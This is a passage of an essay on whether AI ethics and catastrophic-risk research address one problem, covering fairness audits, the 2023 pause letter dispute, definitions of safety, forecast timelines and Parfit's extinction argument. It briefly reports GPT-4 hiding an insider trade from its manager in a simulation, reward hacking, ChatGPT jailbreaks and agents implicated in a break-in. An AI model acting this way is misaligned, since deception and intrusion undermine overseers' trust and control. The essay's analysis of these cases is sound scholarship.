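# Are AI ethics and AI catastrophic-risk research one problem or two?

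## Two research fields and what it would mean for them to share a problem

Two research communities have formed around different harms from artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics researchers study the harms and injustices of AI systems as people build and use them, focusing on fairness, accountability and transparency. Catastrophic-risk researchers study how AI could cause very large or irreversible harm, and how to prevent it. They often call their field "AI safety", but others use that name for work on any harm from AI. Both communities want AI to benefit people, but they have argued for years over whether they are working on the same problem.

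### What each field does

A typical study in AI ethics is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software already on sale that classifies faces by gender. It was least accurate for women with darker skin, so the people it served badly were easy to identify. They published the study at the first conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now known as FAccT. The field's other main venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also dates from 2018. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues trace AI ethics to older work on the social effects of algorithms, and write that it gained momentum once systems in use began to do visible, documented harm. They add that its researchers put the experience of affected communities at the centre, with varying rigour.

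In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave the language model GPT-4 the job of a stock trader in a simulation. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Nobody lost any money, and the result is interesting because of what a more capable system might do with the same skill. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, but describes the worry that a larger model might learn to deceive broadly and systematically in the service of a hidden goal.

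Much catastrophic-risk research concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its central technical aim is alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. Paul Christiano defines alignment this narrowly, while some authors extend it to cover what society should want. Bo and colleagues trace the field's ideas to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on machines that outperform people in every domain. For a long time the field had no conference of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) lists only workshops and panels at the large general AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Much of the discussion took place on a website, the AI Alignment Forum. More recently, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has run a conference that draws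 both communities, and Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants through its 2026 meeting.

Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. For example, it might audit how a lender uses a scoring model rather than test the model alone. AI ethics has the longer tradition of such work, though the label isn't exclusive to that field. Dividing researchers into two fields is a useful simplification, but some people fit neither side. For that reason, Bo and colleagues avoided the ethics/safety split when they surveyed 93 researchers, and instead sorted them by main area of work: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 normative.

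Häggström, a mathematician whose own sympathies lie with safety research, thinks the difference between the fields is "mostly one of emphasis". He says safety researchers focus on what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control, while ethicists focus on bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the energy that AI systems consume. He acknowledges grey areas between the two, which research on large language models has made more noticeable.

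### From a shared agenda to an open quarrel

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the technical agenda of AI safety an early shape by listing five problems that were ready for experiments. All five concern accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It has to sort rubbish from lost property although it can seldom ask the owners (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional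 shift).

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not fit well with the later picture of rival camps. Amodei and colleagues set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought unnecessary to the discussion and prone to imprecise speculation. They named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own. They distinguished accidents from other harms, regardless of scale. A hiring model that turns women away because its designers chose a careless target would count as an accident, while a camera network that tracks dissidents as its owner intended would not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original paper's problems to real-world cases and looks for what existing frameworks miss in them.

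In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Until a few months earlier, he had thought their names were near-synonyms. The quarrel first became widely visible to the public the following spring, through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people have signed it. Its four questions span both fields: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether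 to risk losing control of civilisation. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause applied only to training models larger than GPT-4, not to other research or to products already on the market.

The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of ever larger language models. All four rejected the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, explained why in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March the four responded in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and named three: worker exploitation and data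 theft, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, for drawing attention to hypothetical risks.

The charge holds for workers and data, which the letter does not mention. It is too strong for synthetic media and concentrated power, since the signatories warned of propaganda and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval. The two sides were closer on measures than their tone suggested. Both wanted watermarks on synthetic media and wanted developers to answer for what their systems do. They disagreed about where the danger comes from. The signatories wrote of systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control, although they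 also complained of a race between laboratories. Gebru and her co-authors saw that race as a set of corporate decisions made for profit. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" and objected that talk of powerful minds hid the people making the decisions.

The Future of Life Institute has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In October 2023 it issued a letter with Encode Justice on both present harms and emerging threats, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. It is hard to say whether the reply contributed to this change.

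### Three ways for two problems to be one

Two problems share a cause if the same thing produces both. They share a remedy if the same measure fixes or reduces both. They share a method if researchers can study both with the same experiments, instruments or theories.

All three tests are trivial to pass if the terms are loose enough. AI is a cause of every AI harm, abolishing AI would remedy them all, and both fields use statistics. The tests become informative when the terms are specific enough to act on or study, such as a particular kind of objective, commercial pressure, law or training technique. Much of the disagreement over the two fields is about how broad a description to accept.

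Air pollution shows that the tests can give different results. Smog and global warming clearly share a cause in a coal-fired power station, which emits both carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. The carbon dioxide warms the planet. The sulphur dioxide forms sulphate particles in the air, which contribute to smog but also cool the Earth's surface by scattering sunlight and making clouds more reflective.

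The remedies can differ. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, lists three main ways for power companies to cut sulphur dioxide: burn coal with less sulphur, fit equipment (usually scrubbers) that removes the gas from the flue, or close plants that lack such equipment. A scrubber can remove 90 per cent or more of the sulphur dioxide but leaves the carbon dioxide. China relied mainly on limits on coal plants and on desulphurisation. Sulphur is only part of smog, and *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* records that haze in China remained severe after large sulphur cuts. But China's smog did fall by 41 per cent between 2013 and 2022, according to the IET's *Cleaning up smog in east Asia could be speeding up climate change*.

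Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, ran eight climate models ten times each under two assumptions about East Asia's aerosol emissions, one with weak air-quality policy and one with strict policy. In the later years of the simulations, emissions in the two scenarios differ by about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which is close to the cut of roughly 75 per cent that China has actually made. The world with strict policy was 0.07 ± 0.05 °C warmer, which Samset and colleagues consider enough to be a main driver of the faster warming since 2010. The models disagree a good deal about the size of the effect, with one showing 0.15 °C of warming and another a slight cooling. For comparison, aerosols from all sources were cooling the planet by about 0.4 °C in 2019.

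So one cause produced two problems, and a good remedy for smog made global warming slightly worse. Closing the plant helps with both because it ends both emissions, although the cooling from the sulphate is lost too. A common cause does not guarantee a common remedy, so each measure has to be checked against both problems. The two problems do overlap in method. Researchers needed climate models to find out how a clean-air policy had affected the temperature, and someone who knew only about lungs would have missed the effect.

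The tests can fail in other combinations too. In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter and their critics agreed on watermarking but disagreed about the source of the danger, so they shared at least part of a remedy without agreeing on a cause. Methods are even easier to share across different problems. Pathologists use microscopes to study infection, and metallurgists use them to study metal fatigue. Disagreements over method can also follow training rather than the line between ethics and safety. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than others did, and to collaborate less across disciplines.

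The case for treating the two fields' problems as separate usually rests on four differences. The harms differ in timing and severity. The systems differ in agency, the degree to which they pursue goals, plan and act without step-by-step human instruction. The problems also differ in tractability, how much progress research can make on them with the tools and evidence available now. None of these differences settles any of the three tests on its own. The same chimney can produce smog that damages lungs this winter and carbon dioxide that warms the planet for centuries. A difference in timing or scale matters here if it comes with a different cause, remedy or method.

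The case for unification, the view that the fields work on one problem, rests mostly on shared causes. One is the misspecified objective, where a system is given a goal that differs from what people want, usually because the goal is a measurable stand-in. The others are corporate incentives and concentrated power. The coal example applies to this argument as well. Even if one of these causes were shown to lie behind both kinds of harm, it would still be unclear whether any single measure reduces both.

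Whether the two communities should merge is a separate question from whether they share a problem, though people often treat the two as one. Häggström proposes an alliance. He describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who hold that the greatest danger is too much caution and regulation. He argues that ethicists and safety researchers are natural allies against them, because both want developers to proceed carefully. This argument relies on a common opponent, so it would be just as good if the two fields had nothing else in common.

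The usual argument that the two problems aren't close, which is that safety takes attention away from ethics, is no better as evidence about the problems themselves. Häggström considers two neighbouring fields, A and B, and their union C. If the attention available for C is fixed, whatever A gains B loses, but if interest in A makes people care more about C as a whole, B may come out ahead. He calls this an empirical question, and it is about budgets and press coverage. Neither outcome would show whether the fields share a problem, since two teams working on the same disease can compete for one grant, and two teams working on unrelated diseases can both gain from a new hospital.

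Häggström does go further in one place, where he endorses a plea by the blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022 users were tricking ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander responded that the leading companies do not know how to control their AIs, and that until somebody solves this, neither the people who want less racist AI nor the people who fear being killed by it will get what they want. His claim that both groups need the same remedy is reasonable for everything a system does against its makers' wishes. But that remedy would not help the workers and artists in DAIR's statement, who object to things the companies do on purpose.

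### What a definition can settle

A quicker way to make the two problems one is to define them that way. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and surveillance then counts as safety research just as much as work on AI-enabled terrorism or rogue agents. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

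Harding and Kirk-Giannini easily find people who describe AI safety in terms of catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who include several prominent AI researchers, define "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that sufficiently advanced systems may pose to human survival or lasting human control. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum said their main reason for creating it was the danger from misaligned powerful AIs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if shown it, but would keep using the narrow one in practice.

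Their argument for the broad definition uses conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's standard research programmes belong together and helps to reduce harm from AI.

On how well a definition in terms of catastrophe explains the field, they point out that much of the field's central work, such as making models robust to attack, training them on human preferences and interpreting their inner workings, concerns present systems as much as future ones. These techniques seem to apply largely regardless of the kind of risk, and such a definition would exclude much of this work. They add that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of their training text, and that many catastrophic scenarios are larger versions of harms that social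 researchers already study.

Under the three tests, these are claims of shared method and shared cause. They are the strongest part of the argument, and whether they are true doesn't depend on the definition used. The example of hate speech and bombs is specific enough to check, but it concerns what a model says. It doesn't obviously extend to the goals an autonomous agent might pursue, which account for most of the concern about existential risk.

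For the practical job, they imagine two research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent and consults every expert in preventing harm. The other does the same, but first excludes anything that does not address future catastrophe. They argue that the second community will probably prevent less harm, because it discards some options before comparing them. They also argue that the restriction invites gatekeeping, because researchers with similar experiments will be treated differently depending on whether they frame their results in terms of future systems, and that it lets companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of present harms.

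The argument works if everyone ranks projects correctly, because discarding options then cannot help. But real committees rank badly. A field with a narrow remit can protect a small, unfashionable line of work that a broad committee would vote down, and both catastrophic-risk research and the study of algorithmic bias have at times been small and unfashionable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an ideal broad community with a restricted one, which is not quite the choice that funders face. They also consider the related worry that catastrophic risk would lose its priority under their scheme. They reply that it would keep its priority if the work deserved it on the merits, and they suspect that it does not. Many catastrophic-risk researchers would accept the definition but reject the suspicion.

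Even the broad definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Research on the harm a company's market power may do counts as safety research, but whether anyone has a right to such power is a separate question. Proposals for accountability aim primarily at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Some researchers value transparency for its own sake, because they think people are owed it when a machine makes decisions about them. Accountability and transparency are two of the three words in the name of the field's main conference, so much of what AI ethicists do falls partly or wholly outside the definition.

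The choice of words has consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field shape what its members read, whom they work with, which results they take seriously, and whom governments and journalists treat as experts. A ministry that convenes "AI safety experts" will invite different people depending on what its officials mean by the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms appear in the same venues, that laboratories not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support safety work that does not mention catastrophe.

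Putting two problems under one name does not show that they share a cause or a remedy. If a law classed smog and global warming together as atmospheric harm, a scrubber would still remove the sulphur and leave the carbon dioxide. Likewise, reserving the word "safety" for catastrophe does not show that a hiring model that discriminates and a trading agent that deceives its manager go wrong for different reasons. To show that, someone would have to examine the model and the agent.

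## Whether the time horizon separates them

The most familiar reason for keeping the two fields apart is the calendar. Biased hiring software turns people away today, while an AI system that escapes human control for good is still a forecast. The argument has three premises:

1. AI ethics concerns harms that already exist.
2. Catastrophic-risk research concerns systems that do not yet exist.
3. Problems that arise at different times need different work.

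Objections to worrying about distant AI risks are older than ChatGPT. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) collected several. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence (AI that outperforms people across most domains) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, also an AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention.

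The argument returned in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes hostile replies to the statement, including one from the law professor Ryan Calo, who wanted attention to go to privacy, bias and environmental damage because those harms are happening now.

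These critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Crawford points to people whom AI is already hurting. Ng thinks the future is too uncertain for anyone to work on it productively. Etzioni bases his argument on a predicted date. People group all three reasons under "near-term versus long-term".

### What the two labels mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the two labels run four things together:

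- Capabilities: whether research looks at current AI systems or at much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it looks at immediate effects on society or at effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether it looks at effects that people understand fairly well or at speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it looks at effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and writers switch between them, sometimes within one definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is a 2017 guide to AI policy by Miles Brundage. He defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced.

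This confusion has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on such AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable work on the danger would be today.

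The table below applies the four scales to four cases. Each entry is a judgement, and a reader could reasonably move several of them.

| Case | Capabilities | When the impacts fall | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now, though a lost job can affect a whole career | High, since auditors can measure the bias | Serious for each applicant, modest for society unless many employers use the same tool |
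| Feeds that rank posts by engagement | Today's | Now, and building up over years | High for how the feeds work, low for their effect on politics | Small for most users, possibly large across a population |
| AI-assisted weapons | Today's and somewhat better | Now in combat, later through arms races | Mixed | From one wrongly chosen target to a major war |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | Well beyond today's | Start date unknown, possibly permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

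Hiring software and loss of control are far apart on every scale, so they divide cleanly, but the feeds and autonomous weapons do not. Prunkl and Whittlestone list autonomous weapons among the usual examples of near-term issues, which is correct by the date of the technology. By the size of the worst outcome, weapons are much closer to the catastrophic end. A researcher who calls them a near-term problem and one who calls them a catastrophic risk could both be right, because the first is classifying by date and the second by severity.

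Cases like these are also easy to neglect. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they study the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists now or soon will, largely because others had paid so little attention to them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a practical case for the same middle ground, based on the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and once they are clear it is often too late to change them. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both problems.

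The distinction is still used under other names. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, uses "proximate" safety for the fairly tractable risks of existing systems and "structural" safety for longer-term risks from more capable ones. It defends the split by arguing that the two kinds of risk place different demands on African institutions, but it also warns that weak proximate safety can increase structural risk.

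### Are the premises true?

AI ethics researchers do write mostly about existing harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two literatures and finds that current and near-term effects on labour and the environment feature much more in ethics papers, while the vocabulary of catastrophe appears only in safety papers. But existing harms can have long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could make inequality permanently worse, and whether applications that rely on large amounts of data are already changing what people expect of privacy. Research on how a social media feed alters public debate over a decade is also AI ethics, though most of the effects it studies have not happened yet.

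The premise about catastrophic-risk research fails to distinguish the danger from the systems researchers study. No existing system can take permanent control from humanity, but researchers run most of their experiments on existing models, as Scheurer and colleagues did with their insider-trading simulation. Some incidents have also happened outside simulations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traced one of them, the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, to OpenAI's own agents. Those who worry about accumulative risk, existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms, think that systems already in use contribute to it.

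The conclusion depends most on the third premise, that different times call for different work. As with the smog and the warming from one chimney, timing alone does not establish this, and the problems must also differ in some other way. One such difference is certainty, since an auditor can compare a hiring tool's decisions with what happened to real applicants, but nobody has such records for a system that does not exist. A 2023 article in Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argued that different people are best placed to deal with the problems AI worsens and those it creates. That may well be true, but it is a difference in expertise and authority rather than timing.

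Baum takes a better defence of the premise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2014 that building and studying a broad, general intelligence is fundamentally different from building and studying a narrow one. If so, studying hiring software would teach a researcher little about a system that might one day escape control. This view was easier to hold then, when each AI product did one job. Today an employer can use the same general-purpose language model to rank job applications and as an agent. Goertzel could still be right that some further step separates these models from dangerous ones, but his claim would then be about capabilities and would not depend on when someone takes that step.

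### Three attempts to join near and long

Several authors have answered the argument from time by looking for work that serves both ends of it. Baum proposes three kinds.

The first is a change in professional norms. Baum wants AI researchers to see benefit to society as part of their job, and thinks they are easiest to persuade with present problems such as discrimination or unsafe medical robots. He expects the norm to last, as norms against slavery and racism have, so that researchers will still hold it when today's distant technology arrives. Some of them may also start to think about future generations.

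Baum's second proposal is technical research that he calls "timeless". His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that the near/long distinction was unnecessary for its problems. Baum (2016) had already compared two harms that society may want to prevent: a drone that targets terrorists also killing civilians, and, later, a superintelligence that trades shares attacking people. He described both as negative side effects of a machine built for another goal. The description fits loosely, because the harms have different causes. The drone may kill civilians because it cannot tell them from fighters, or because its commanders accept their deaths. The share-trading machine would attack because it had calculated that attacking would serve its goal. Better image recognition might fix the drone but would not stop the share-trading machine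 from attacking. Baum grants that some technical research interests only one side.

The third proposal concerns policy. Lawyers who write rules for today's AI learn how the technology works, and governments that hire AI experts for today's problems will have them when harder ones come. Baum adds that lawmakers can phrase rules generally so that they outlast any particular technology. One suggested wording that Baum repeats, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", would still apply after almost any change in AI, mainly because it is so vague.

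Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the research directions, policies and collaborations people settle on now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone who cares about those outcomes should follow present debates. People who work on present problems can also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead. This is probably true, and it gives each community a reason to read the other's work, but it does not make their problems identical. Paediatricians and cardiologists do different jobs, even though childhood diet affects the risk of heart disease at sixty.

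Legal precedent is a more specific version of the same idea. Writers in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, want regulators to oversee every major stage of AI, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning. They argue that both present and future harms require this, and that many of the steps needed against short-term harms are first steps towards regulating advanced systems.

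Suppose a law requires employers to test hiring software for unequal results. Comparing selection rates between groups would not show whether an AI agent is hiding its aims from its operators. But the regulator's power to demand documents, and a staff able to read them, would carry over to work on catastrophic risk. In terms of the three tests, the two problems would share part of a remedy, because they could use the same institution but would need different measurements.

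A precedent can also be a poor guide. When Sætra and Danaher wrote, the European Union's draft AI Act classified risk mainly by the area in which a system is used. They approved of the extra care this brought to critical infrastructure, but judged the approach inadequate for AI risk as a whole. A system that is dangerous because of its general abilities belongs to no particular area. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which suggests that the draft's approach was too narrow.

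Sætra and Danaher take their own reason for joining the two debates from corporate risk management rather than from early choices or precedent. A company plots each risk by its likelihood and impact, then responds in proportion while keeping all of them in view. On their tentative matrix, bias is very likely but has less impact than extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely but has the greatest impact. They compare the situation to that of a chemicals firm, where a competent board would plan both for spills this year and for the eventual end of the firm's carbon-intensive business.

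They also trace a path from present to possible future harms in public services. Discrimination is a near-certain harm there today. If water and electricity come to rely on AI, people might gradually lose control of them. At the end of the path, a runaway system might use the water supply to kill.

The matrix is a sensible way to stop the two groups from treating a ranking of risks as a choice between them. But companies use it because their risks differ. A firm can discuss a spill and an obsolete business model at the same meeting, but it will send a clean-up crew to deal with one and strategists to deal with the other. A risk manager may even decide to tolerate one risk while treating the other, an option that Sætra and Danaher explicitly leave open for extinction. Their path through the water supply is a better argument for continuity, because its later stages share the same dependence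 on AI. The argument applies less well to the first stage, since a welfare office can discriminate without controlling the water supply.

One passage in Baum counts against his own attempt to reconcile the two fields. He traces much of the concern about advanced AI to an ethical view on which future lives count as much as present ones. People who hold this view care about whatever could alter humanity's whole course, so they weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all against biased software. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality drives opposition to racism. People who start from concern for future lives treat AI as one of several threats to the long-run future, while people who start from opposition to discrimination treat it as one of several means of injustice. On this description, time horizon does separate the fields, but the difference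 is in what their members value.

### If advanced AI is a few years away

The terms "near" and "long" imply a gap that many forecasters think has shrunk. Häggström points out that in 2020 and 2021 people mostly measured the time to transformative AI in decades. Ajeya Cotra's estimate, the most thorough of that period, had a median about 30 years away. By 2024 many estimates were under ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" because it invites confusion when applied to something leading experts expect this decade.

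Most 2026 forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The dates mean little without an exact definition of AGI. The annual *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its 2026 predictions with AGI in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so there is no clear way to score the prediction a year from now.

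Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has suggested testing for it by training a system on knowledge from before 1912 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

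The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts something narrower, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August the group reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

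The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median year for AGI was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. By the definition Lee reports, AGI must beat a specialist in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median forecast for that was 80 per cent. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

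Part of the spread in dates therefore comes from the definitions. A company could prefer its AI to its programmers in 2028 while AGI as the panel defines it was still twenty years away. A looser definition brings the date closer still. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 per cent of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI only as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is too small to represent the field, but those respondents would not describe AGI as a "system that does not yet exist".

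Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement over dates, and recent experience favours the earlier ones. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. However, eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that reach to 2050, and Todd had already argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and has admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to prod governments.

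If the short forecasts are right, the argument from time is much weaker. Baum defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or could be built "within a small number of years". If Hassabis is right, human-level AI is near-term by that definition. Even the expert panel's 2050 is now 24 years off, just inside the 25 years that Etzioni allowed in 2016. A law passed this winter will probably still be in force in 2029, so it would apply directly to the advanced system, not just set a precedent for it. A doctoral student who starts this autumn might well graduate after the Automated Coder arrives.

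Short forecasts do not make the fields' problems the same, however. Two problems can become urgent in the same year and have nothing else in common. Short forecasts also leave less time for some of the work that could connect the fields. Baum's professional norms would have two or three years to spread, and governments would have the same time to build the expertise he hopes for. The dispute over priorities may also get worse because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone note, people who expect fast progress will find preparation for advanced AI much more urgent than people who expect to have time to solve today's problems first.

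If the panel's median is about right, the old distinction still describes a real difference. Employers will have replaced this year's hiring software several times by 2050, and nobody can yet inspect the system that might be dangerous by then. Researchers studying that future system have to use today's models as stand-ins or work from theory, without knowing how far either will apply. Auditors and catastrophic-risk researchers would have good reason to spend 2026 on different things, though both might lobby for the same regulator.

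## Whether severity separates them

Shorter forecasts weaken the argument from time but not the argument from severity. A biased hiring tool denies people jobs, while the worst outcome that catastrophic-risk researchers study would end humanity, whenever it happened. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes severity as the mainstream basis for dividing AI risks. People usually draw the line by how widely a harm spreads and whether society could recover from it.

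The size of the harm alone is a weak reason to treat AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research as two problems, since harms come in every size from one lost job to eight billion deaths. Severity separates them only if extinction differs in kind from a disaster that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that it does.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed the difference between the 99 per cent war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

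His reason was what the survivors' descendants could go on to do. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two otherwise very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would count all the future happiness lost. People who care little about such sums but value science, art and progress towards a wholly just world would regret losing the highest achievements in these areas, which were still to come. So someone concerned mainly with justice, as many AI ethicists are, could accept Parfit's comparison without being a utilitarian.

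Longtermists build on the same fact about time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and that stars will go on forming for trillions of years. Thornley, in a *Summary* of their paper, defines strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend one version about how good our actions are and another about what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second if they think, for example, that we shouldn't break a promise even when breaking it would have the best effects.

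In the 2020 blog post *against longtermism*, a critic took an early draft to mean that people should ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. That overstates the definition, because the most important feature of an action need not be the only one that counts. But the difference may be small in practice, because nearer effects will rarely change which action is best if the far future contains enough lives.

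Most people answer as Parfit expected. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his question to British and American samples in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with 80 per cent of people dying in the middle outcome instead of 99. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent of the British and 19 per cent of the Americans thought the second step was larger. Reminding participants that survivors could have a long future raised the British share to 50 per cent, and describing that future as free of war, crime and depression raised it to 77 per cent.

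Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think about the victims unless something directs their attention to the future. Their survey cannot show who is right, but it does show that extinction is a different kind of loss only if one expects a long and good future and counts its absence as a loss. For people who think only of those who would die, extinction is a somewhat larger version of the war that kills 99 per cent of people.

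### The expected-value calculation

Someone can give priority to preventing extinction without thinking it likely. The usual argument uses expected value, calculated by multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and adding up the results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a choice between a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble saves 100 lives on average, so it is the better choice by this method.

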